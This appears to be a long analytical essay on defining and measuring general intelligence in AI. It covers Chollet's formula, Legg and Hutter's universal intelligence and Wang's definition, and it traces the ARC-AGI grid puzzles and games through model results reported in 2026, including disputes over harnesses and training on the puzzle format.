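Evans's program for solving geometric puzzles would score close to zero on this version, because its code already contained the general solution.

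Priors are the part of the solution that the initial system explains by itself:

P = [H(*Sol*) − H(*Sol* | IS₀)] / H(*Sol*).

Only knowledge relevant to the skill being learned counts as priors. For example, adding an encyclopedia of botany to a system that is learning chess hardly increases its priors for chess.

Experience is the relevant and new information that the system receives during training. At step *t*, it is the amount by which the new data could reduce the remaining uncertainty about the solution:

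E at step *t* = H(*Sol* | IS at *t*) − H(*Sol* | IS at *t*, data at *t*).

Chollet adds up these amounts over the curriculum and divides by H(*Sol*). Information counts as new until the system absorbs it, even if the system has received it before. Suppose a fast learner absorbs everything it needs in ten steps, while a slow learner needs a hundred steps of the same curriculum. Only the first ten steps count toward the fast learner's experience, but all hundred count toward the slow learner's.

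### The full formula and a toy case

For a set of tasks, Chollet's measure of intelligence is

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ *p*(C) · GD / (P + E)].

Here ω is the value that the tester places on a task, and GD is the developer-aware difficulty. The sum covers every curriculum C that brings the system to the threshold, with each curriculum weighted by its probability *p*(C). Curricula on which the system fails contribute nothing, so a system that succeeds only half the time gets a lower score. The denominator is all the relevant information the system had, from its initial state and from training. Informally, Chollet defines intelligence as the rate at which a learner turns experience and priors into new skills at valuable tasks that involve uncertainty and adaptation.

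A simplified example with one task shows how the formula works. Suppose *Sol* has a complexity of 100 bits, ω times θ is 1, and each system has only one possible curriculum, on which it always reaches the threshold. System A starts with little relevant knowledge, while System B's developers gave it most of the answer.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization difficulty | 0.4 | 0.1 |
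| Priors | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Experience | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Difficulty / (priors + experience) | 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11 |

Both systems end up equally skilled, so a test of skill could not distinguish them. By Chollet's formula, A is about seven times as intelligent as B on this task. B's prior knowledge lowers its score in two ways, by raising the denominator and by reducing the developer-aware difficulty in the numerator. The length of the solution cancels out, so the ratio is the number of unexplained bits divided by the number of relevant bits received, which is 40/50 for A and 10/90 for B.

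A's three figures add up to 0.9 and B's to 1.0, and the definitions allow both. A's difficulty is 0.4, less than the 0.5 that remains after priors and experience, because difficulty depends on the best possible program for the training situations, while experience depends on the data that A received. If A's feedback was incomplete, that program can contain information about the solution that A never got, in this case 10 bits.

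A can reach the threshold after receiving only 50 of the 100 bits because it can pass with a program other than the shortest sufficient one, which the definitions use as their reference. Unless A makes a lucky random choice, it must use a different program, because a program computed from its initial state and its data contains essentially no information beyond them. The ratio therefore measures how far A started from the reference program, not how A arrived at its answer.

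### The trouble with algorithmic complexity

Nobody can calculate these figures for a real system, because no program can compute algorithmic complexity for every object. A search can approach the true value from above by running more and more programs for longer and longer and keeping the shortest one that has produced the object so far. The estimate eventually reaches the true value, but there is no general way to tell when it has. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) shows that no computable function can stay within a fixed number of bits of the true value for all objects.

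Gurevich also shows that generalization difficulty depends on the programming language used to measure length. Changing the language changes any complexity by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. But that constant can be arbitrarily large, and because difficulty is a ratio, adding a large constant to its numerator and denominator can change it greatly. In his example, the numerator is 1 bit and the denominator is 100 bits, so the difficulty is 1/100. In a language where every complexity is a million bits greater, the same task has a difficulty of 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, which is at the opposite end of the scale.

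In the toy case, the same change of language would raise A's ratio to about 20,000 and B's to about 11,000. The extra million bits remain in the numerator but cancel out of the denominator, because priors and experience are differences between complexities. A would still rank first, but its ratio would be less than twice B's instead of seven times. Some other systems would swap ranks. For example, a system with 90 unexplained bits and 100 received scores 0.9 and ranks above one with 10 unexplained and 20 received, which scores 0.5. After the change, the first would score about 10,000 and the second about 50,000.

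The natural reply is to choose one language with as little as possible built into it and use it for every measurement. Gurevich accepts that this could work in principle. He also thinks the mathematics matters little to Chollet's approach, since Chollet proves no theorems with it. In his view, algorithmic complexity can still serve as inspiration. He finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it.

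### Whose tasks, and whose priors

The formula also requires a list of tasks, with a threshold and a value for each. Chollet acknowledges that these choices are subjective. Someone interested in human-like intelligence would give high values to tasks that matter to people and no value to the rest.

These values can change which system ranks higher. Suppose system X has a ratio of 0.8 on visual puzzles and 0.2 on legal questions, while system Y has 0.4 and 0.5. If both tasks have a value of 1, X leads 0.5 to 0.45. If legal questions have a value of 2, Y leads 0.7 to 0.6. The list of tasks must also be the same for both systems. Otherwise, a machine that learns a single game very efficiently could outrank a person who learns thousands of things somewhat less efficiently.

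Comparing machines with people also requires some agreement about what people know to begin with. Chollet divides innate human abilities into reflexes and other basic features of the senses and movement, strategies for learning, and knowledge about the outside world. He thinks a test should pay particular attention to innate knowledge about the world, because it gives people a head start on some tasks. He bases his account of this knowledge on the theory of core knowledge from developmental psychology, which describes knowledge that people have at birth or are disposed to acquire soon afterwards.

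Gurevich summarizes the theory of core knowledge from a 2007 paper by the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler. According to the theory, people divide the world into separate objects, treat some of them as agents with goals, and have basic notions of number and geometry. Spelke and Kinzler thought there might also be a system for representing social partners. Chollet proposes that a test of human-like general intelligence should assume only core knowledge, so that people and machines can start from similar priors. Such a test would exclude puzzles that depend on reading English.

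This restriction narrows the range of tasks. Aguilera Briones warns that definitions based on efficient learning may become tied to one class of abstract puzzle, so that the test measures aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. Chollet's formula does not require such puzzles, but priors are much harder to control for when a task involves law, medicine or anything else people learn from books.

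### Pretraining and evolution

A large language model has trained on trillions of tokens before a user gives it a new puzzle, and it is unclear whether this pretraining should count as priors or as experience. Read literally, Chollet's definitions make it part of the priors, because IS₀ is the system when training on the task begins. But one could count the training phase from the start of pretraining, which would make the same text experience.

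Whether pretraining counts as priors or experience matters because priors cannot exceed 1, since no system can start with more than the whole solution, while experience has no limit. Suppose a solution has a complexity of 100 bits, and a fact worth 10 of them appears repeatedly in the pretraining text. If pretraining counts as experience and the model learns the fact only on the fiftieth occurrence, the fact contributes 50 × 10 = 500 bits, or 5 after dividing by the solution's 100 bits. If pretraining counts as priors, the fact contributes only 10 bits, or 0.1.

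Treating pretraining as priors counts what the model learned from its examples but not how many it needed, which is one of the things Chollet wanted to measure. Treating pretraining as experience counts the repetition too, but then a model's score on a small puzzle depends on its entire training history. Even if complexity were computable, outsiders could not calculate either figure for the leading commercial models because they do not have the training data.

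The same question arises for people, whose brains are the product of evolution. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) restates Chollet's measure as the speed at which a system acquires skills, divided by its experience, knowledge and structural priors. It adds that this definition accounts for the skills that natural selection builds into animals. By this standard, a spider shows little intelligence when it spins an intricate web, because it didn't have to learn how. Evolution would then count as priors, as pretraining does on the literal reading.

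There are reasons to treat the human genome and a model's training data differently. The genome has about three billion base pairs of at most two bits each, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. The text used to train a large model takes up several terabytes and includes worked solutions to many of the problems a tester might set. However, Chollet's formula counts only information relevant to the task, so these sizes do not determine how large the priors are for a particular task. An adult has also had years of schooling. If we count the adult's experience from the start of the puzzle but the model's from its first training token, we penalize only the model for slow learning.

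### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) used algorithmic complexity to define intelligence twelve years before Chollet did. Its informal definition is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent acts, and its environment returns observations and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins both coins if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins turn out to be heavily biased, an intelligent agent should notice and change its guess.

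Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, so the definition cannot weight them equally. They give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter regard the preference for 10 as a mark of intelligence and want a measure that rewards it on average.

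The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), summed over all environments μ.

V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the complexity of that environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess, which is fairly complex. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after each observation.

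Because the agent does not know which environment it is in, this measure rewards adaptation, but it subtracts nothing for prior knowledge. An agent whose designers had stored good strategies for many of the simplest environments would score well even if it learned little. In the toy case, B might score higher than A because it would lose less reward while learning. Legg and Hutter place no limits on how the agent works internally, so their definition does not distinguish reasoning from recombination.

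Chollet rejects measuring all intelligence on a single absolute scale, without reference to human beings. He argues that researchers can currently assess intelligence meaningfully only on tasks relevant to humans. A critic could answer that a measure tied to human tasks is a poor test of a mind suited to very different problems, and Chollet's formula does allow a tester to choose other tasks.

Universal intelligence also depends on the choice of programming language, which affects the weight of each environment. In a language with a one-symbol command for chess, chess would carry a large weight and Deep Blue would score much better. Legg and Hutter expect such effects to be small for reasonable languages. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to relate intelligence to decision-making in many environments but rejects their use of Occam's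 razor to justify the weights. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that the measure is computable only in the limit, so building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

### Adaptation with limited resources

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". The resources include computing time and memory. Chollet's formula counts only information, though he mentions that one could add the efficient use of computation, time or energy. A system that tests a billion candidate programs before it finds a solution can therefore score as high as one that finds it on the third attempt, if both had the same priors and experience. Wang's definition gives a reason to prefer the second system.

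*The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) distinguishes a system's ability to solve problems at time *t*, S(t), from the rate at which that ability changes, S′(t). Wang calls the ability "skill" and considers the rate closer to what people mean by intelligence. An ordinary program has a constant S(t), so its rate is zero. In most machine learning, the rate is positive during training and falls to zero as the system settles into a fixed way of responding. In a system that keeps adapting, the rate stays positive and roughly constant.

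Like Chollet, Wang thinks skill is a better sign of intelligence in humans than in machines. Humans start with fairly similar abilities, so a person who is more skilled at a given age has probably learned faster. Computer systems can start from very different levels. One that scores 90 today may have scored 90 since its first day, while another may have risen from 20 to 60 in a week. A single score does not show which is learning, so Wang recommends measuring how scores change with experience.

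It is unclear how this definition applies to a language model whose parameters no longer change. If only lasting changes count as learning, its rate of learning is zero. But such a model can perform better after it reads a few examples in a conversation, and a tester who counted that improvement would find a positive rate, at least until the conversation ended.

Wang recognizes overlap between his definition and Chollet's but thinks Chollet's puzzles are too specific because they rely entirely on vision. He does not expect any single test to settle how intelligent a system is, only to contribute evidence. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, proposes giving success at tasks a slightly larger role in his definition, which would bring it closer to how people talk about the intelligence of animals and human experts. Michael Timothy Bennett, another AGI researcher, also defines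 intelligence as adaptation with limited resources.

### A useful definition or the true one

Chollet offers his definition of intelligence as a useful one for directing and measuring research, not as the one true definition. Wang similarly distinguishes a dictionary definition, which describes how people already use a word, from a working definition, which proposes how to use it for some purpose. Following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, he requires a working definition to be similar to common usage, exact, fruitful for research and simple.

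Of these requirements, Chollet's definition best meets fruitfulness, because it gives researchers a reason to build tests that limit priors and experience. In theory it is exact, but only once someone has chosen a programming language, a list of tasks and a point at which training begins.

Whether Chollet's definition matches common usage is more contentious. When Gurevich asked Leslie Valiant about the definition, Valiant agreed that Chollet had a model but asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponded to. Valiant, a Turing Award winner who has proposed his own model of a human capacity he calls educability, doubted that any model could match the broad everyday idea of intelligence. Aguilera Briones points out that the definition does not state whether a system need only perform tasks that people give it or must also set its own goals, a question that matters for AGI in particular.

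Chollet's practical advice does not require calculating the formula. A tester can choose tasks that neither the systems nor their developers have prepared for, compare only systems with similar priors, and limit how much the systems can practise. If these controls hold, differences in skill give some indication of differences in efficiency.

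## Puzzles and games built to be unseen

ARC Prize's tests follow this advice. Chollet published the first in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which ARC Prize now calls ARC-AGI-1. Both it and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of puzzles on colored grids. ARC-AGI-3 (2026) consists of small video games without instructions.

For these tests, E in the schema for novelty-based definitions is the system's training data plus everything its developers prepared for, and L is the performance of ordinary people. The tests cannot directly check the schema's final clause, which requires reasoning rather than recombination, so they use unfamiliar puzzles instead. A system that solves a puzzle whose rule appears nowhere in its experience must have worked out at least part of that rule itself.

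People design each task by hand and give it its own rule, so solving one does not solve the next. The tasks assume only core knowledge, such as the idea of an object. ARC Prize hides the tasks it uses for official scores. It also has people try them, because a machine's low score would mean little if the tasks were too obscure for people to solve.

### A grid puzzle

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format that ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 share. The solver sees a few demonstration pairs, typically three, each with an input grid and the output grid that the puzzle's rule produces from it. The solver then receives a new input grid and has two attempts to construct the correct output. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colors.

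Suppose the first input of a puzzle contains three blue shapes of two, three and five cells. The output is the same, except that the five-cell shape, at the bottom of the grid, is red. The rule could be that the largest shape turns red or that the lowest one does. In the second pair, the largest shape is at the top and turns red again, so the rule isn't about position. The third pair has a square of four cells and an upright bar of three. The square turns red, so the rule isn't about height either. The solver then gets a grid with six shapes and must return it with only the largest in red.

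The only knowledge this puzzle requires is how to see adjoining cells as one object and compare sizes. The next puzzle might be about symmetry or filling holes. Each rule comes with only three examples, so a solver cannot learn it the way an image classifier learns to recognize cats, from thousands of labelled pictures.

### The first two generations

Two people tried the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on its newest test and the history of the earlier ones, puts the average human solving time at about 30 seconds.

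Machines did poorly for years. In a 2020 contest with 913 teams, the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of operations that its programmers had written by hand. By Chollet's developer-aware standard, much of that skill belonged to the programmers. Language models that answered without intermediate reasoning also did badly, and making them larger did not help much.

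Two methods changed this in 2024. Test-time training, which adjusts a network's parameters on the demonstration pairs of the puzzle it is solving, raised the best contest score to 53.5%. The other method has a language model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3, which works this way, reached 75% at $200 a puzzle and 88% at over $1,000 a puzzle, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post that tracks the scores. By June 2026, ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores, showed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 98.5%.

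Some of these puzzles require very little training data. CompressARC, a much smaller system that Chollet and colleagues describe in their report, has only 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. It starts from random parameters for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone, searching for the shortest description of it. It solved 20% of one set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Its developers built in some priors suited to grids, but it could not have memorized a similar puzzle because it had never received one.

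ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules, many of which require several steps or treat shapes as symbols. More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles, and ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. The average solving time was about five minutes. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. By December, ARC Prize (2025) had verified scores of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a puzzle, and 54% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro running with Poetiq software that made it repeatedly check and revise its answers, at about $30 a puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026.

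### Training towards the format

Some of this rise may reflect practice on similar puzzles. Chollet and colleagues found a sign of this when they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Google's model that reasons at greater length. The model received the grids as rows of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither the test nor any colors. Its reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colors ARC puzzles assign to those numbers. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the model's training data contained a good deal of ARC material.

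By itself, this is weak evidence about the hidden puzzles. ARC Prize publishes hundreds of puzzles so that people and machines can learn the format, and a model trained on the web could have picked up the code from those. The larger concern is that developers who know the format can have a model write new puzzles in the same style, solve them, keep the solutions an automatic checker confirms, and train on the reasoning behind them. According to ARC Prize, this loop can produce millions of puzzles. Each hidden puzzle would still have its own rule, but that rule would often be close to one the model had practised. Success would then show only local generalization, as with the robot that had made coffee in ten million kitchens.

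At least one team, Nvidia's NVARC, openly used machine-made puzzles. It won the 2025 contest with 24% on ARC-AGI-2 by combining them with test-time training on a fairly small model. Chollet and colleagues believe the leading commercial models have also benefited from training on such material, but cannot tell whether the developers intended this or how much it helped. So nobody can say how much of the rise from 3.0% to 92.5% came from better reasoning and how much from practice on similar puzzles.

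Chollet and colleagues also argue that current models reason well only in subjects that their training data cover, whereas human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way. The puzzles offer limited support for the claim about people, because they require only knowledge that everyone has and so can't show how well people reason about subjects they know nothing about.

### A game without instructions

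ARC Prize responded by changing the format. It set up a small game studio and released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and, depending on the game, can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green meaning "go", and nobody tells the player what the goal is.

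Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial that a player can sometimes pass by luck. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones, and the studio checked that a million steps of random play would not complete them.

One of the games is called s5i5, a name chosen to reveal nothing about how it works. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* includes notes that GPT-6 Astra kept while playing it. The screen contains colored mechanisms whose lengths the player can change and cells that control them. In one entry, Astra recorded that a control at position (59, 11) acts on the mechanism in color 14, one at (39, 4) acts on color 9, and one at (49, 18) rotates something. A new player can learn this only by clicking and comparing the screen before and after. The order of moves also matters, and one of Astra's plans was to extend the color 8 mechanism, retract the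 color 10 one, and then shorten color 8 again. The player also has to work out which arrangement completes the level.

The studio required every game to differ from existing video games and from its own earlier ones. It considered two of its games probably too similar if one program could solve both and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs joined together. This is a practical version of the program-length measures of novelty, with working programs in place of the shortest possible ones. The test is lenient, because two games that each take 100 lines to solve would fail only if all 100 lines were the same. If 60 lines were the same, a joint program would need 140 lines, which is only 30% shorter than 200, and the games would pass as distinct.

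ARC Prize published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden. It uses 55 of the hidden games to test commercial models through their developers' online interfaces, and calls this set semi-private because the games pass through other companies' computers and might leak. It reserves the other 55 for its contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and use different mechanics, so that practice on the public games helps less.

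Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize considered it for the test only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this threshold, so it does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the way the score works makes a result well below 100% likely.

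### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 scores how few actions a system needs as well as whether it finishes. An action is a key press or click that goes to the game. Reasoning before a move is free. For each level, the human baseline *h* is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level on their first attempt at the game. If a machine completes the level in *a* actions, its score for the level is

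*S* = [min(1.15, *h*/*a*)]².

Suppose the baseline is 10 actions. A machine that also takes 10 scores 100% for the level, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 would score 1%. In practice, ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human median to save money, so the lowest score for completing a level is about 4%. The limit of 1.15 prevents a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the result.

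Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A machine that matches the baseline on the first four levels and fails the last scores 10/15, or about 67%. One that completes all five but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each scores 25%. The final score is the average over all games.

ARC Prize penalized wasted actions so heavily because the two leading entries in a 2025 preview contest tried as many actions as they could, hoping to hit on a winning combination. A person forms an idea of how a game works and tests it, which usually takes fewer moves. The number of actions therefore measures how much experience a player needed, one of the quantities in Chollet's formula, though it counts only experience within the game and not pretraining.

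Before the release, ARC Prize expected this measure to keep separating people from machines, because even a machine that could finish a game might need far more exploration than a person. The first results didn't test that reasoning, because the leading models hardly finished anything. In an April 2026 revision of its paper, ARC Prize gave the best score at release as 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. If every game had five levels, a model could get about that score by matching the human baseline on the tutorial level of one game in thirteen and completing nothing else.

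Scores stayed low into May, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5. They then rose quickly, to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July and 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July.

### One model, two harnesses

Part of the difference between models came from the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can use during a test. ARC Prize originally gave every model the same short prompt and no tools because it wanted to measure the model, not the skill of whoever built software for it.

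An early experiment supported this choice. Researchers built harnesses with access to only three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tested the harnesses on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another game. ARC Prize concluded that strategies suited to familiar games do not carry over reliably to unfamiliar ones.

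OpenAI objected that the common harness put its models at a disadvantage. Its models reason privately before each reply, and the harness discarded that reasoning after every action, though GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold at most about 42 frames. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

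Chollet largely accepted this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports his view that a harness is unfair if it was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He said general settings that every customer can use are fair, as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on the 55 semi-private games with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory management features, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

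| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

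The harness made more difference than the reasoning setting. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Astra should have had little private reasoning to retain at "none", so much of the gain may come from keeping a usable history of the game. ARC Prize did not report the effects of retained reasoning and game history separately.

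Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

Astra's results also contradicted ARC Prize's prediction about efficiency. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now thinks the leading models' performance is nearly all-or-nothing, with a model making no progress until it understands a game's mechanics and then playing about as efficiently as people do.

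Other developers soon reached similar scores. The following table gives some of the results that ARC Prize had listed by 20 November 2026.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 17 October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
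| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the grid puzzles but differ by about 70 points on the games. That gap would be surprising if both tests measured the same general ability to handle novelty. Inkling may have had more practice on grid puzzles, or the games may require abilities that the puzzles don't, such as exploring and keeping track of a long history. The harness could also explain some of the gap, since the listed result for GPT-6 is its Provider Adapter score and weaker models may have run on the Standard harness.

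### How far Astra's result reaches

Astra's score is good evidence that it can learn in unfamiliar surroundings. It had to work out the rules and goals of hidden games, and random play would almost never have got past the tutorial levels. It also used fewer actions than most people who completed the same levels. A system that could only repeat stored solutions would have had none for these games unless they, or very similar ones, had been in its training data.

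Astra's records of its play support this reading. It reduced each scene to its own compact notation, which tracked objects, rules and unfinished plans. In a separate trial with a research harness called PRO-LONG, it could also write and run code. In tu93, a maze-like game with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way, then one for the rules of combat, and then one to predict how the patrols would move. It used another program to check its predictions against the screen. A system that only reacted to familiar-looking scenes would not have needed these checks. However, ARC Prize treats this trial as a measure of the model and its tools combined, because its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. With the Provider Adapter, where Astra scored highest, ARC Prize could not see the retained reasoning.

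The comparison with people is less exact than the 96% figure makes it look. ARC Prize paid its testers $5 for each game they solved in a 90-minute session, which gave them a reason to finish quickly and little reason to save clicks. Trying a move can be quicker than thinking about it. Astra had no time limit, and its reasoning did not count as actions. But the baseline leaves out everyone who failed to complete a level, which makes it harder for a machine to beat.

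A system can also be efficient in actions but not in other resources. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. This difference would matter under Wang's definition but not under Chollet's formula. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000, yet the test gives no extra credit for solving a puzzle with fewer tokens.

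Nobody outside OpenAI can say how novel the games were to Astra. The format had been public for more than five months, and a developer could have trained a model on many imitation games. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting. It tries to discount such scores but acknowledges that it can't ensure that developers leave the public games out of their work. It had also been sending the semi-private games through commercial interfaces since the spring. None of this shows that OpenAI trained on such games, and the hidden games were meant to differ from the public ones. But the score of 99.9% is better evidence of system-centric novelty than of developer-aware novelty, because the hidden games were probably new to Astra individually, while its developers knew what type of game to expect.

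The harness also raises the question of which system the score measures. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a test that erases a model's reasoning after every move seems to handicap it. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should solve the games using only its own notes. Astra fell well short of that at 62.7%. The higher score is more relevant to anyone who buys the model with its memory features. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% without Nvidia's harness, cleared every level with it. Any judgment of the model alone would therefore depend heavily on how much of the surrounding software counts as part of it.

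Even a perfect score would reflect performance in only a narrow range of situations. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. A player who sees a control lengthen a bar once can rely on it, whereas a doctor who sees one patient recover after a treatment has learned much less. Each level also has a fixed goal that someone designed to be reachable. Much human work involves noisy evidence, other people's changing wishes and problems that may have no solution.

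ARC Prize cites this narrowness as a reason not to call Astra an AGI. The foundation considers the result meaningful progress towards generalization, but notes that the games are tightly bounded in scope and format and do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had also said that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

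### The residual gap

Each time machines have come close to beating one of its tests, ARC Prize has introduced or planned another. This looks like the shifting of standards that AI researchers complain about. ARC Prize replies that its tests measure a "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI. That gap changes as AI improves, so its tests must change too to remain informative.

This practice follows a rule Chollet stated in December 2024, that people will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 were examples of tasks that still separated people from machines, and beating them closed part of the gap but did not prove that AGI had arrived. Anyone who had promised to accept a high score on ARC-AGI-1 as proof of AGI would be changing their standard by asking for more,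 but ARC Prize made no such promise about ARC-AGI-3.

The rule does affect how to interpret a low score on a new test. ARC Prize looks for tasks that people can do and current models can't, so the first scores are low by design. Similarly, an exam written only on topics a student had failed before would show the student's weaknesses, but not how much of the course the student had mastered. Neither the 0.50% score at the release of ARC-AGI-3 nor the 99.9% score therefore showed how close AI was to human ability.

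Showing that the rule has been satisfied is also hard, because one good example proves that a gap exists, but failing to find one may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough. The best available evidence is how much effort such tests take to make and how long they last. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before o3's result. Scores reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 between fifteen and sixteen months after its release, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months. The studio had people test 414 candidate games to build ARC-AGI-3. If future tests take more effort to make and last only weeks, the case for a large remaining gap will weaken, even if ARC Prize can always find one more example.

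ARC Prize expected action efficiency to keep people ahead of machines, but Astra surpassed the human baseline on it within six months. This failed prediction does not refute the definition of AGI, but it is a reason for caution when ARC Prize or anyone else names the next ability that machines supposedly lack.

ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Such tests would fit its own rule poorly, because few of the people who came to its testing center could advance a science or design a better AI model. A test like this could measure something important, but failing it would no longer show that a machine falls short of ordinary human ability. Requiring a system to pass it before calling the system an AGI would raise L from what most people can do to what a few specialists can do.

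## Whether reasoning and recombination are opposites

The final clause of a novelty-based definition requires a system to reach its answers by reasoning rather than by recombining parts of its training data. This assumes that a system cannot do both. Whether this is true depends on what "reasoning" means, what counts as a part, and what the system may do with the parts.

### Three senses of "reason"

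Suppose someone asks a system whether 4,527 is divisible by 9. A common shortcut is to add up the digits and check whether the sum is divisible by 9. The sum is 18, which is divisible by 9, so 4,527 is too.

People use "reason" for at least three things the system might do here. Multi-step success means getting right answers, by any method, to problems that take several steps. Following a valid procedure means adding the digits, or doing something else that reliably works, rather than remembering that 4,527 is on a list. Understanding means grasping why the procedure works. Every power of ten is one more than a multiple of 9 (10 is 9 + 1, 100 is 99 + 1), so a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9.

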